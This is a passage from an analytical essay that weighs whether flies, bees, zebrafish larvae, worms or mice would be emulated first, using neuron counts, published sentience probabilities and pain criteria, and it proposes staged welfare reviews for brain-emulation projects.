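Only the fly and the bee clearly change places between the first two columns. For a fly's expected weight to exceed a bee's, flies would have to be more than 6.9 times as likely as bees to be sentient at *a* = 1, more than 2.6 times as likely at *a* = 0.5, or even slightly more likely at *a* = 0. Duffy's averages make flies very slightly less likely to be sentient, so the fly has the lower expected weight at every exponent.

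Flies meet more criteria than bees but get a lower probability, partly because the criteria concern pain, while Duffy started from broader opinions about consciousness that Waldhorn, Davis and colleagues published in 2019. Daniela Waldhorn put both insects in the category "probably yes", for different reasons. Bees learn well and communicate, but she saw little evidence that they have a pain system. Flies behave less impressively, but there was compelling evidence that they feel lasting pain after an injury. Someone who worries mainly about pain therefore has more reason to place the fly later in the order than Duffy's averages suggest.

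These opinions also came before the 2022 insect review. Like flies, cockroaches meet six criteria, yet Duffy gives them a probability of only 0.27. The probabilities are a useful check on the order, but they don't replace the newer evidence.

Marcus Davis gave ranges instead of categories, with 5 to 50 percent for flies and 2 to 50 percent for bees. At the low ends, flies are 2.5 times as likely as bees to be sentient, just short of the factor of 2.6 needed for the two to swap places at *a* = 0.5. That factor is based on a count of 960,000 neurons for the honeybee. *Arthropod spatial cognition* gives about 810,000 for a worker, which lowers the factor to 2.4, so the two insects would swap. Using Raji and Potter's higher count for the fly as well lowers it to 2.0. At the high ends, the two are equally likely to be sentient, and the fly stays in front at any exponent above zero.

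If someone proved that flies are sentient and the bee's probability stayed at 0.47, flies would be 2.1 times as likely as bees to be sentient. That isn't enough for a swap at *a* = 1 or *a* = 0.5. The fly would move behind the bee only if the exponent were below about 0.4. But the bee's probability would probably rise too, because a proof about flies would make it harder to doubt that bees are sentient.

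For the same reason, we shouldn't combine a high estimate for one insect with a low estimate for the other. Most reasons to doubt that bees can feel, such as their small brains and lack of a cortex, apply to flies too. Duffy's ranges run from 0.07 to 0.92 for flies and from 0.04 to 0.91 for bees. Taking 0.92 for flies and 0.04 for bees would imply that flies are over 20 times as likely to be sentient, and would produce a swap even at *a* = 1.

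### How much of the fly's lead is missing research

In 2022 flies met six criteria and bees met four. *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues, 2024) probably adds a fifth for bees. Bees touched on one antenna with a heated probe groomed that antenna for an average of 6.7 seconds in the first two minutes, and the other for 0.8 seconds. With an unheated probe, the difference between the antennae was too small to rule out chance.

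Over the full 25 minutes, bees groomed the touched antenna more than the untouched one whether or not the probe was hot, so the evidence for wound-tending comes from the first two minutes. Gibbons and colleagues say bees might now count as showing "strong evidence for pain", the same category as flies.

The fly's remaining lead depends on how we treat unsettled criteria, which an insect has neither clearly met nor clearly failed. Let *q* be the chance that an insect would meet such a criterion if researchers studied it properly. The fly's expected final score is 6 + 2*q* and the bee's is 5 + 3*q*, so the fly leads by 1 − *q*. The lead is half a criterion if *q* is 0.5, and reaches its maximum of one criterion if we count every unsettled criterion as failed (*q* = 0).

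Nobody knows the value of *q*, and it may differ between the two insects. No insect has clearly failed a criterion, which might suggest a high value, but Barrett strongly disagreed with a reader of the insect review who inferred that insects would probably turn out to meet all eight criteria. Barrett said that most of the gaps contain too little data to predict either way. The bee's point for motivational trade-offs is also disputed. If we treat that criterion as unsettled too, the fly's lead doubles to 2 × (1 − *q*).

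Another approach is to ignore untested criteria. *Why Protect Decapod Crustaceans Used as Models in Biomedical Research* uses a different list of 17 criteria and reports that decapods meet all 14 on which researchers have tested them. If we counted only settled criteria, the fly would meet six out of six and the bee five out of five, so they would tie. This method is too generous to use alone, because an animal tested on only one criterion would get a perfect score if it met that one.

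Even if the fly really did lead by one criterion, the order by expected weight probably wouldn't change. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra criterion doubles the odds that an animal is sentient. If the bee's probability is 0.47, the fly's would be 0.64, or 1.4 times as high. The fly would then move behind the bee only at exponents below about 0.16.

### The zebrafish larva and the fruit fly

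Neuron counts are too uncertain to rank the zebrafish larva against the fly. The usual figures give the fly 1.4 times as many neurons, but *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) notes that the exact number in the larva is unknown. *ZAPBench* (2025), a test of how well models predict activity in the larva's brain, reports about 190,000 likely cell bodies in images of one larva, including glia and other cells that aren't neurons. If three quarters of them are neurons, the larva has about 142,000, slightly more than in the fly's connectome. Raji and Potter's count of 199,380 neurons in the fly would put the fly ahead again.

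The probabilities don't settle the order either, because it depends on how we judge very young vertebrates. Duffy's figure for carp almost equals the fly's, but Duffy reused the crab's figure for carp. To take two invented numbers, giving the larva 0.7 because it is a vertebrate would move it behind the fly at any exponent from 0 to 1, while giving it 0.3 because it is a week old would keep it in front.

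### The mouse and the worm

The mouse stays last as long as we are nearly certain that it is sentient. If its probability is 0.9, no other animal can be more than 1.11 times as likely to be sentient. Even a bee that we knew to be sentient would come after the mouse only if the exponent were below about 0.03, so that neuron count made almost no difference to how much an animal can feel.

The worm's place at the front of the order is almost as certain. Its probability of 0.07 may be too high, because the average includes Waldhorn's "probably no", which Duffy converted into a chance of 10 to 35 percent, while Davis put the worm below 1 percent. Duffy's median for the worm is 0.004.

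If we took its score at face value, the worm would no longer come first in the order by evidence. With five criteria, it would tie with the bee, and on the 2022 scores it would come after the bee. The score matters much less for expected weight. Even if we were certain that the worm is sentient and gave the zebrafish larva a 0.45 probability of sentience, the worm would still come first at any exponent above about 0.14.

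### When one copy is more detailed than another

These comparisons all assume that the emulations are equally good copies. But researchers may improve a fly model for years before they build their first model of a bee or a mouse. The fly model may then be more likely to keep what feeling requires, and this difference can change the order too.

Suppose this chance is 50 percent for a detailed fly model and 5 percent for a crude bee model. The fly model is almost ten times as likely to be sentient as the bee model, and it moves behind the bee model even at *a* = 1. If a crude mouse model also has a 5 percent chance, the fly model is five times as likely to be sentient as the mouse model, and it moves behind the mouse model when *a* is below about 0.26. These percentages are illustrative, but a tenfold difference between an early model and a mature one is easy to imagine. A team could therefore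 reduce expected suffering more by choosing which model to run than by choosing which species to copy.

### Ties, reviews and similar species

Because so few places are certain, ranking groups makes more sense than ranking individual animals. The worm comes first, the mouse last, and the zebrafish larva, fly and bee share the middle. Waldhorn similarly sorted animals into categories, from "very probably yes" to "very probably no", without giving numbers. Waldhorn warned that the steps between categories may not be equal, and that the evidence for two animals in the same category may differ in strength.

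Funders are also likely to pay for the work in stages that match these groups. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly, a small fish or a bee, would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that a mouse project would cost a billion or more. A funder could require a welfare review before paying for each stage, while it can still refuse.

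A review could use the "3Rs" that already guide research on vertebrates: replacing animals where possible, reducing the number used, and refining experiments to cause less harm. Crump and colleagues recommend the 3Rs for insects. For emulations, a team might replace a run of the whole brain with a model of one circuit, reduce the number of runs, and leave out injury signals unless the experiment needs them. Such precautions needn't be burdensome. In the antenna experiment, although British law didn't require either step, the researchers calculated how many bees they needed and chose a temperature that does no lasting harm when the contact is brief.

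If a team held a review only for each new species, it would miss improvements to its existing models. Zanichelli and colleagues rate brain models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. A team could hold another review whenever its fly model's rating rose, for example because the model had gained a form of learning, even if its neuron count stayed the same.

When two species are similar, it may be better to choose the one researchers know more about. Raji and Potter counted 218,000 to 226,000 neurons in three species of mosquito, about a tenth more than they found in the fruit fly. Neither this difference nor the eight criteria, which reviewers apply to flies and mosquitoes as one group, gives a strong reason to choose one over the other. But researchers know far more about how a healthy fruit fly behaves, so they would be more likely to notice if something went wrong in its emulation.

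Choosing a well-studied species also avoids treating a lack of research as a sign that an animal is less likely to suffer. A team that ranked animals by evidence would make this mistake if it emulated a beetle before a bee because beetles meet fewer criteria. Crump and colleagues make a related point about living animals, advising against a general policy of replacing vertebrates with insects. The drawback of choosing a well-studied species is that researchers can copy it more accurately, which may also make the copy more likely to feel something.

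### The case for keeping neuron count

Neuron count is the simpler measure. All five animals have a published count, while the probabilities for the mouse and the zebrafish larva had to come from other species. Two of the four researchers in Waldhorn's team thought it was a bad idea to publish any probabilities. One of the four, Jason Schukraft, argued that such estimates weren't yet reliable enough to act on, and that publishing them too early could do some harm.

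A count is also hard to manipulate. A laboratory that wants to emulate bees can't change how many neurons a bee has, but it could decline to fund research into whether injured bees seek painkillers, then point out that bees haven't met that criterion. A team could still understate a count by leaving out the nerve cord, or by describing its animal as a fish with 100,000 neurons when the adult has 10 million. Other researchers could easily spot either choice, and neither would rank a mouse below a fly.

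Finally, the order by neuron count is close to the order by cost, so teams are likely to follow it as a welfare rule. This similarity is also the rule's main weakness. If the rule never changes what a team would have done to save money, it protects no animal, and it may make a budget decision look like a welfare decision. A team could follow the order exactly and still run a fly emulation a million times with its pain pathways switched on.

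One compromise is to use neuron count to decide which group of animals to model next, and evidence of sentience to decide what precautions each group needs. The fly could then still come before the bee, but the six criteria it meets would be a reason to review a detailed fly model before anyone sent it signals of injury.
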